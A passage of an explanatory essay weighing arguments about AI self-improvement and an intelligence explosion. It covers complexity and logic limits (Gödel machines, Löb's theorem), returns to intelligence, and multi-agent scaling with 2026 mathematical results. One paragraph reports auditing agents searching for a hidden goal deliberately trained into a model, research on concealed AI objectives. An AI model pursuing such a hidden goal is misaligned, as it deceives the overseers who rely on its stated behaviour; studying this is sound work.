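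That is evidence for one part of the complexity argument, because knowledge that helps with the next discovery also adds to what the next discoverer must learn. But much of this burden comes from educating each new scientist from scratch, and AI companies avoid that by copying a trained model that already covers many fields. The copies still need to learn what people or other AIs have discovered since training ended, and anything that nobody wrote down. The burden of knowledge should still affect them much less than it affects people.

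### Building without understanding

Evolution produced the human brain with no understanding at all, and farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The arguments above are therefore wrong to assume that designers have to understand what they are improving.

Modern AI is a closer example. Developers start with a network whose billions of numerical settings are more or less random. They show it some text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and calculate for every setting whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. Then they shift all the settings slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this process, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times produces a capable model. Nobody decides what any individual setting should do, and usually nobody knows what it does once training is finished.

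This is a very good reply to the claim that a mind can't create something more complicated than it can understand. But it doesn't show that a mind can do so efficiently, because a designer who doesn't understand the system has to rely on trial and error.

Simon uses another example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, to show how feedback from each trial reduces the number of trials needed. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts on average.

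Some safes fall between these extremes and click only when a whole group of dials is right. The table gives the average number of attempts for different group sizes, and the time they would take at one attempt an hour.

| Dials that must be right together for a click | Average attempts | Time at one an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 25,000 | nearly 3 years |
| 5 | 10 billion | over a million years |
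| 10 | 50 billion billion | nearly six million billion years |

The dials in a group are like interacting parts of a design. If a burglar could find out which dials interact, he could search each group separately. Understanding helps here mainly by making that possible.

Gradient descent works so well because it shows, for every setting at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. This requires a measure of error that changes smoothly as the settings change. Developers have no such guidance for many of their most important choices, such as the basic design of the network, the mixture of training data, or the kinds of behaviour to reward, so they have to settle these by experiment, which takes computing power and time.

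Even partial understanding reduces the number of trials needed. Someone who knows only that two changes don't affect each other can test them separately. Designers can therefore put resources into understanding a system or into running trials, and will usually do some of each. The complexity argument holds only if the resources required by the most efficient mix grow faster than AI's abilities, and the human limits described here don't establish that they do.

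### What carries over to AI

The limit of about four chunks applies to human brains, and there is no reason to expect the same number in an AI. The amount of text a language model can take into account at once is called its context window. Some models have windows of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), enough for several long books. Everything in the window is available word for word, without chunking.

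An AI can have a whole text available without working out how all of it fits together. A million tokens form about 500 billion pairs and roughly 8 × 10²⁷ groups of five, so even a very capable AI has to ignore nearly all the possible interactions. Like people, it will do much better with systems that divide into modules. The useful limit for an AI may therefore be how many things it can relate correctly at once. That number could be far above the human limit and still far too low for a system in which everything affects everything else.

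Ordinary software is a favourable case because people have already divided it into files and functions. Porting a program, which means rewriting it in another language or for another kind of computer, is even more favourable. The old program shows what the new one should do, and its tests help show whether each piece works. One example is a major port in July 2026 of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Success at such work is good evidence that AI can handle programs much too large for a person to keep in mind. It is weaker evidence that AI can design a better mind, because there is no finished original to compare the result with.

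The code that trains an AI is modular in the same way, but the trained network may not be. Simon expected evolved systems to have modules because they grew out of stable intermediate forms. Gradient descent adjusts all the network's settings together and doesn't need to assemble stable parts first, so it is less likely to produce modules. Researchers often find that a single artificial neuron responds to several unrelated things, and that the network spreads a concept over many neurons.

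Researchers have still made some progress in understanding what goes on inside language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were mostly short. This is far less than an engineer understands about a chip.

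AI can do some of this work. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the method covered far more neurons than a team of people would want to explain by hand, and it can be repeated with a stronger model.

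In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents look for a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into another model. A single agent usually failed. The agents did considerably better when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, which is roughly how people get past the limits of one mind.

Being an AI gives a model no shortcut to understanding how AIs work. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two paths, one that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. To find out how it does arithmetic, a model has to study itself from the outside, as the researchers did.

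## Whether mathematics limits what a mind can design

Some critics think designing better minds is difficult in principle as well as in practice. They cite theorems about computation, information and logic, which apply to people and to any AI, however intelligent.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, the work needed by every known method that always finds the exact answer grows exponentially. Suppose designing minds is like that, and each part added to a mind doubles the work of designing it. A thousand times as much computing power would then allow only about ten more parts, and a million times as much only about twenty.

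The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. At one combination a second, the number of years needed to try them all would have 1,993 digits. With a machine a trillion times as fast, it would have 1,981.

Even so, exponential growth in the work needed to add parts doesn't settle the value of r, because complexity theory measures the size of a problem rather than ability. If each new part doubles the work and raises ability by 50 percent, r is about 0.58. If each part also doubles ability, r is 1. For r to fall towards zero, the really pessimistic result, each part would have to add only something like a fixed amount of ability.

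In the essay that criticised Naam's quadratic model, Gwern also reconstructs a broader version of the argument and disputes almost every step. The argument is that most problems that matter are hard in this sense, so the best AI could solve only slightly bigger ones than people can. The rewards would also be only slightly bigger, and AI would change little.

Theorists usually classify a problem by its hardest cases, but typical cases can be far easier. In a satisfiability problem, for example, a computer has to find true-or-false values for many variables that together meet a list of conditions. No known method can solve the worst large cases in a practical amount of time. Yet Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose program turned a satellite-planning task into a satisfiability problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions, then solved it in 14.5 seconds.

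Typical cases aren't always easy, though. Encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in almost every case. Nobody knows whether designing a mind is more like planning or code-breaking. Gwern points out that spies often avoid the hard problem by stealing the keys or exploiting faulty software.

People also change problems to suit whoever has to solve them. A warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person can still find its way if the owner sticks barcodes on the floor. Similarly, AI researchers adopted the transformer partly because it trains efficiently on the kind of chips they already had. An AI could also search only among designs that are easy to improve, though the best designs might not be among them.

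Ashby adds that searching a model can be much faster than searching the real thing. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams took a few months with pencil and paper to work out where Neptune had to be, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Ashby's own chess calculation shows how easy it is to overestimate a search. He calculated that looking two moves ahead for each side, with ten pieces a side, would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. But he let all ten pieces move at once. If only one piece moves at a time, as in chess, the same machine would need about 13 seconds.

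Gwern's reply about rewards is that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at about 2882. The ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 percent per game, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. (This treats the score as a chance of winning, although a draw counts as half a point.)

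That is a good reason to take an AI seriously even if it is only slightly better than people. But like the rewards of sexual selection, it has little bearing on self-improvement, because doing research doesn't require beating a rival.

Gwern's remarks about long sequences of actions are more relevant. If a research project requires 500 steps to all go right, and each has a 1 percent chance of error, the project succeeds 0.7 percent of the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent raises the success rate to 8 percent, about twelve times as high.

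### Whether a program can outgrow its own description

The algorithmic information in something, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros contains very little, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it.

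*Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to a mailing list about self-improving AI, includes the argument that a machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is, strictly speaking, false. In a reply that McCabe (2008) quotes in the same discussion, Peter de Blanc imagines a machine that builds copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than its builder's. The series never ends, and no two machines are the same. Only finitely many machines have descriptions below any given length, so some of the copies must be more complex than the original.

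But the increase is extremely slow. The programmer Matt Mahoney, who had posted a "rather trivial" self-improving program in *A model of RSI*, argued that a program working alone can add only about the logarithm of the number of steps it runs. Anyone who wants to reproduce its successor can run the original program and stop it after the right number of steps, t. So, apart from some small terms,

information in the successor ≤ information in the original + log₂ t

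After 10³⁰ steps, far more computation than any company has used to train a model, the program could have gained about 100 bits, roughly enough for a 12-character password.

The theorem is correct, but algorithmic information is a poor measure of ability. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares a self-replicating strand of RNA in a tidal pool with the planetary ecology that grows from it. Even if the strand implied the whole ecology, the ecology could do far more in a given time.

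Chess shows why a program's speed matters. A program that plays perfect chess could fit on a few pages, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. But no existing computer running it could finish the first move before the Sun burned out. A good modern chess program is much longer and plays a strong move in seconds. Replacing a short, slow program with a fast one can therefore greatly increase useful ability, and the theorem doesn't forbid it.

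AlphaGo Zero did roughly this when it taught itself Go. Its trained network had tens of millions of numerical settings. But if its random choices had come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, anyone could in principle have recreated every setting by rerunning the same short training program. All of its skill at Go would have fitted within Mahoney's limit. Conversely, a program that copies out coin tosses can gain any amount of information without learning anything.

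In a 1952 paper, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. His broader question was whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He concluded that it can if the designer lets it learn from its own experience, because part of the design then comes from the environment, which supplies information the designer never had.

Ashby's later paper treats problem-solving as selection, in which producing possible answers is easy and intelligence lies in picking the right one. He describes hesitating between two plumbers and then asking a secretary to telephone one of them. His choice between two names is worth one bit, while the secretary has to find the number among 50,000 in the directory, which is worth 15.6 bits. A small choice by one person has caused a much larger one by another, and Ashby thought people could build machines that would amplify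 their choices in the same way.

This approach also shows that picking one design out of N takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers. Reaching that minimum requires questions that each eliminate half of the remaining designs. For Ashby's thousand components with a hundred settings each, the minimum is about 6,644 answers, compared with 10²⁰⁰⁰ trials for the blind search. An AI that needs facts about the world, or about how networks behave at a larger scale than it can simulate, has to get some of those answers from experiments. Information theory therefore gives some support to the argument that experiments limit progress, but the minimum is too low to show how much they limit it.

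### Machines that demand proof

An AI that rewrites itself could make itself worse by mistake. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that avoids this by making no change without a proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its complete initial code, its surroundings and the goal it should maximise. It looks for a proof that switching to a new program now will achieve more than carrying on with the old one. When it finds one, the machine switches to the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

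Keeping the old program leaves open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also has to show that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, given the axioms. For example, a machine with a 100-year life might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. If its success depends only on how much it computes, and it does nothing useful in those ten years, the new hardware has to be at least about 11 percent faster to be worth building.

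The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer can list them, some true statements can't be proved from them. Some of those statements might concern useful rewrites. Schmidhuber isn't very worried, because people couldn't prove them from the same axioms either. He also notes that some of the most discouraging theorems concern infinitely many cases, whereas a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of them.

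A much bigger obstacle is the time it takes to find the proofs. The initial searcher tries proof-finding programs and gives the shorter ones more time. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, and the right program is 100 bits long, the search can take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program directly. Since this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem, complexity theorists would still class the search as optimal. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to remove the delay, but it would first have to find a proof that justifies the change.

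### Why a system cannot vouch for itself

A machine that requires proof faces another problem when it builds a successor. Suppose the successor will take any action it can prove safe. The first machine can't check all those actions in advance, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both machines use the same logic, the first machine has to prove that its own logic is reliable.

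Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false, though the first claim seems harmless.

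The proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P". Gödel had shown how to construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then check the proof and establish that S is provable. Together with S itself, this gives P. So if S is provable, P is provable too.
2. Now suppose the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Combining this with step 1, it can prove that if S is provable, then P.
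3. But that is exactly what S means, so the system has proved S.
4. The system can check that it has proved S, and step 2 then gives P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then "if P is provable, then P is true" means that the system is consistent. A system that could prove its own consistency could therefore prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied these results to self-modifying AI in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains that each agent in their setting can vouch only for a successor with a weaker logic, meaning one that proves fewer statements. After many generations, the agents might be much faster and better informed than the first, but they would reason from much weaker principles.

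Logicians have found several ways around the obstacle. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, mentions allowing the successor to prove theorems but not to act on them, which is safe but not very useful. He also describes two ways to build an endless line of agents that can each justify activating the next, without their deductive power falling below a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle by departing from the usual assumptions.

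### Testing instead of proving

An AI that doesn't require proof can avoid these problems. People can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable, but they still use it to improve their tools and methods. AI companies choose between models largely by testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later experiment in self-improvement, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

Proof also gives less certainty than it seems to. A proof about how an AI will perform in the world depends on assumptions about what the world is like. Hibbard concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine could at best show that its statements are true with some probability.

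*Is there a model for RSI?* also argues that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already have to be that intelligent. But an agent can check an answer without being able to find it. For example, someone who doesn't understand the moves in chess can still tell which of two chess programs is stronger by having them play each other and counting the wins.

Small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck, so confirming them statistically takes many tests. Suppose an AI solves about half of a large set of tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the old and new versions must each attempt about 400 tasks. For a one-point improvement, they must each attempt about 39,000. Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, so self-improvement in ever smaller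 steps would require ever more testing. An AI could reduce the number of tasks needed by giving both versions the same ones or by testing many changes together.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' scores on programming tests and their potential for further self-improvement. Choosing the highest-scoring agent each time may therefore lead to a worse result several generations later.

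Rare failures are a more serious problem. If a new system fails disastrously on one task in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99 percent chance of missing it, so the obstacle from Löb's theorem matters more for safety than for speed. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how an AI could reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself, so that an intelligence explosion would still serve human interests. An AI that skipped this reasoning might improve at least as quickly, but with less assurance about the result.

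Designers can also combine proofs with tests. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring self-modifications to come with proofs. For instance, an AI might prove that a faster routine gives the same output as the one it replaces, and use tests to judge whether a new training method produces a better model.

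### How close the limits are

None of these theorems is specific to the human brain, so none gives a reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. Gwern illustrates this with a parable about two roundworms, which have 302 neurons each. One worm argues that finding the best route through a maze gets exponentially harder as the maze grows. It concludes that a creature with 1,000 neurons would do only slightly better than a worm while using more than three times as much energy. Larger brains can do far more than the worm predicts, even if it is right about mazes.

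The parable shows that the worm's argument would have been equally persuasive at any level of intelligence, so the argument can't establish where returns become small. That requires evidence about how much more a smarter mind achieves in practice. Humans may still be closer to their limits than worms are to theirs.

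## How much more smarter minds, or more minds, achieve

Chess provides the longest record of how a machine's performance at a mental task improves with more computing power. In 1982 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other while searching different numbers of half-moves ahead. Each extra half-move took about six times as much computation and added roughly 200 Elo points, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. Each doubling of computation therefore added a little under 80 points. A common rule of thumb for later programs is 50 to 70 points per doubling, and less when they search for so long that most games are draws.

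In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against Good. The ratings of chess programs had risen almost in a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence, I, brought only linear gains in its ability to design. Intelligence would then grow at the rate

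dI/dt = k log I

which makes it rise roughly like T log T, where T is the time elapsed. That is barely faster than a straight line. Suppose I starts at 2 and grows by log₂ I units a month. The first doubling takes 1.3 months and the ninth takes 54.

Felten found it very plausible that designing machines is like this, though he didn't claim to know. He thought people who believe in an intelligence explosion should explain why designing machines is different.

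But Elo ratings are already logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. The table shows what happens if each doubling of computation adds 70 points.

| Doublings of computation | Lead in Elo points | Odds against the original program | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
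| 1 | 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 350 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 700 | 56 to 1 | 98% |

Each doubling adds the same number of Elo points, but it increases the odds by a growing amount and, after the first few doublings, the expected score by a shrinking amount. All three columns describe the same games, and none of them measures the ability to design a better chess program.

Felten's equation has a similar problem. It assumes that a designer's skill determines the *amount* it adds to intelligence each month. In software, skill may instead determine the *percentage* improvement, and the equation becomes dI/dt = k × I × log I. Intelligence then squares itself in each equal period, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Squaring I still only doubles the designer's skill, so the returns on intelligence are as poor as before, but the result is an explosion. Neither version is a forecast, because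 neither allows for improvements getting harder to find. Felten is right that an explosion doesn't follow "unquestionably", but the evidence from chess doesn't rule one out.

Toby Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation, and that developers have already done this once. Over that range, models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to doing useful programming, even though the return was terrible when measured by error.

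### People at the top of the range

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is better evidence about research, because it followed people who later did research. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests were too easy to tell very able children apart, so he gave 12- and 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admissions test.

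In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1 percent of ability as children, more than 25 years earlier. The higher their scores, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication. This held separately among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so the higher scorers weren't ahead just because more of them had gone to graduate school.

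The differences in ability were fairly small. On a bell curve with the usual IQ scale, the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent averages about 136 and the top quarter about 147. If extra ability stopped mattering at an IQ of 120, as people sometimes claim, those 11 points should have made no difference.

This is decent evidence that returns don't flatten out within the human range, but much weaker evidence about how large they are. Park and his colleagues recorded whether people had at least one patent or publication, which reveals little about how valuable the work was. Children with high scores may also have been more interested in science or had better teachers. And because careers are partly contests, someone slightly ahead of a rival may win the place in a good laboratory and then publish more because of the laboratory.

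IQ only ranks people against each other. A person with an IQ of 147 isn't 8 percent more intelligent than one with an IQ of 136, so the study can't provide a value for s, the returns on intelligence in the basic model. It also has no data on intelligence above the human range.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Chollet's 2017 essay was about a mind's surroundings, but in March 2026 he proposed a limit on intelligence itself. Noah Smith quotes him in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* on Noahpinion. Chollet says that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because polishing a nearly round ball hardly changes it. He accepts that clever people aren't quite at the limit and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can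 get most of these advantages from external tools.

A biased coin illustrates such a limit. If about two-thirds of 225 tosses come up heads, the best estimate of the coin's bias has a typical error of about three percentage points. A more intelligent observer can't do better, because the tosses contain no more information. Halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think people are already near the limit at many important tasks because the outcomes are partly random. They predict AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections.

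Weather-like systems have an especially steep limit. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions more accurately then extends the useful forecast by

extra days = 2 × log₂(factor by which the measurements improve)

Measuring 1,000 times better adds about 20 days to the forecast, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times better than the original ones. In the real atmosphere the gains are smaller, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster. A smarter forecaster can make better use of the measurements, but can't recover information they don't contain.

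AI research doesn't usually depend on forecasts like this. A team that can't predict the result of a training run can carry it out and see, or correct it partway through. This uses computing power but doesn't limit how good the final system can be.

One reply to Chollet is that nobody knows how close human intelligence is to the limit. People may be close to the best possible judgement when choosing where to have lunch but far from it in mathematics. Even a small improvement in the ratio can matter in long projects. For example, halving a 1 percent error rate per step makes a 500-step project about twelve times as likely to succeed.

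Smith replies that the other advantages may be enough. He gives the example of the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors are good partly because its employees know countless small tricks that nobody has written down. An AI with enough sensors could collect such tricks and test small changes to them without being cleverer than the employees. He also suspects that some patterns in nature are too complicated for people to understand or explain to each other, but regular enough for a machine to use, as language turned out to be. If so, Chollet is wrong that groups of people with ordinary tools can do almost everything a superhuman AI could.

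Chollet's limit applies to how much a mind learns from each piece of evidence. A million minds at that limit could still collect far more evidence than one and work through it far faster. The argument for an intelligence explosion can therefore still hold if individual intelligence has a ceiling, as long as many minds work well together.

### What more agents add

In October 2026 Naam argued that running more AI agents in parallel gets answers sooner but does much less to solve harder problems. He concluded from experiments with larger teams of agents that the gains on hard problems are logarithmic or worse, meaning that each doubling of the number of agents adds as much as the previous doubling did, or less.

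Models of an intelligence explosion assume far more. In Forethought's toy example, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam calculates that Chan and colleagues assume doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, at a given level of software. Ord's estimate lies in between. He puts the exponent λ for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents at 0.5 to 0.7, similar to that for human teams, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

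The table applies each assumption to the two scales Naam considers, 100 agents and a billion. In the logarithmic row, each doubling of the number of agents adds as much as the first agent produced alone, which is a generous assumption.

| Assumption | Output of 100 agents, relative to one | Output of a billion agents, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times per doubling (Chan and colleagues) | about 570 | over 2.5 trillion |
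| In proportion to the number (Forethought) | 100 | 1 billion |
| λ of 0.5 to 0.7 (Ord) | 10 to 25 | 32,000 to 2 million |
| Logarithmic | 7.6 | 31 |

An intelligence explosion would stop if research output rose only logarithmically with the number of AI agents. At r = 1.2, the fifth doubling of AI software takes about ten times as much work as the first, but there are 16 times as many agents to do it. If output is proportional to the number of agents, the fifth doubling takes 0.63 times as long as the first. If output rises logarithmically, the agents produce only five times as much, so the fifth doubling takes twice as long as the first.

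The experiments mostly support Naam's view on small or poorly organised tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. With the same number of calls to the language model, the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, which could easily have been luck. When the team got two to three times as much computation, both succeeded on 73.9 percent of the tasks.

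Adding agents can even make a group perform worse. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes an experiment by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard in which each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of about 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. The network scientist Holme (2026) warns in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence.

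Li, Li and colleagues studied MoltBook, a platform with over two million AI agents. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence*, the agents did no better at complex reasoning than one leading model. But they weren't organised like a research team, so this mainly shows that having more agents doesn't help without organisation.

Training agents to cooperate can make a team outperform a single agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that teams relying only on clever instructions to cooperate wouldn't last. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), trained teams did much better than a single agent on tasks that divided well. On a task that required a reader to hand work to a writer, a single agent scored 66.9 percent and an ordinary trained team scored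 58.9 percent. A team whose agents were also trained to track what the others were ready to do scored 73 percent.

Understanding AI also describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up with more time. The tests are close to the experiment that Trammell of Epoch AI had called for, and the results support Naam's distinction between speed and difficulty.

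The distinction weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than Naam suggests, because the models he criticises are about how soon the next improvement arrives. If 100 agents find it ten times as fast as one agent would, the next generation of AI arrives sooner, even though no agent has become smarter. Naam's argument is strongest if, as he expects, further progress needs conceptual breakthroughs that today's agents couldn't make in any amount of time.

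There is also some evidence that teams of agents can do things a single agent can't. Understanding AI reports that researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams scored higher on certain tests even when single agents had plenty of time. One of the tasks was finished only by the team. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way.

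A group that can check answers needs only one success, however many attempts fail. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem and a computer can recognise a correct solution. A hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing one, and a thousand are almost certain to. Without a way to check, the agents may have to vote. If each of 101 agents is independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 98 percent of the time, but it is wrong just as often if each agent is right only 40 percent of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a larger group gains less than these figures imply.

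### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematical results can be checked unusually well, and the most impressive result credited to a large group of agents is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI says it ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...*, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of agent time. If Ord's estimate of λ held at this scale, though, a single agent could have done it in one to six years, because so much of the group's work would have been duplicated.

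Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, attributes less than 10 percent of the result to the group and most of the rest to the underlying model. In interviews quoted by Understanding AI, he says he has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested the smaller number against the larger one because it would have cost too much.

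Other results also suggest that model quality mattered more. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and to many others. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, it used about three hours of its "Pro"-level computation per question on average.

Outsiders have verified some of these results more fully than others. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the Lean version didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

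In October OpenAI also claimed to have solved half of another Millennium Prize problem, by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem and said they were satisfied. They said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof doesn't address the other half, the "mass gap".

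The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the proof builds on a very complicated programme Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. He believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is still far off, because nobody has left a similar approach to follow. In AI research too, extra minds can help a great deal with a promising but laborious idea, but may do little when nobody has such an idea.

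The best-checked result came from one mathematician working with an AI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Critch had used as an example of an unproved conjecture. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end.

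The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already had a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and that several separate programs accepted the proof. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

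The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians are also still checking a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, Masullo reached the same result without AI at about the same time.

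### What carries over to AI research

Bad attempts waste more computing power in AI research than in mathematics, because many of them need a training run. When the supply of computers is fixed, running the agents also leaves less computing power for experiments. Large groups of agents should therefore help most with writing code, analysing results and finding improvements that a quick test can confirm.

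More minds may help less with choosing what to work on. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the results at 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon dead ends and responded unimaginatively when their designs had flaws. Running a thousand copies wouldn't obviously fix this, because they would share the same poor judgement. A model with better judgement could, and one such model might be more useful than many thousands of the old ones.

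Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a factor of three. Like any constant speed-up, a threefold one would shorten the time each doubling takes without changing r.

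## Whether AI advances get harder to find faster than AI labour grows

A constant speed-up does not change r, so the main quantitative dispute is about the value of r. If each doubling of AI software takes more than twice as much research as the one before, r is below 1, and progress slows even if AIs do all the research. Economists have studied similar questions in other industries, where research has usually become less productive over time.

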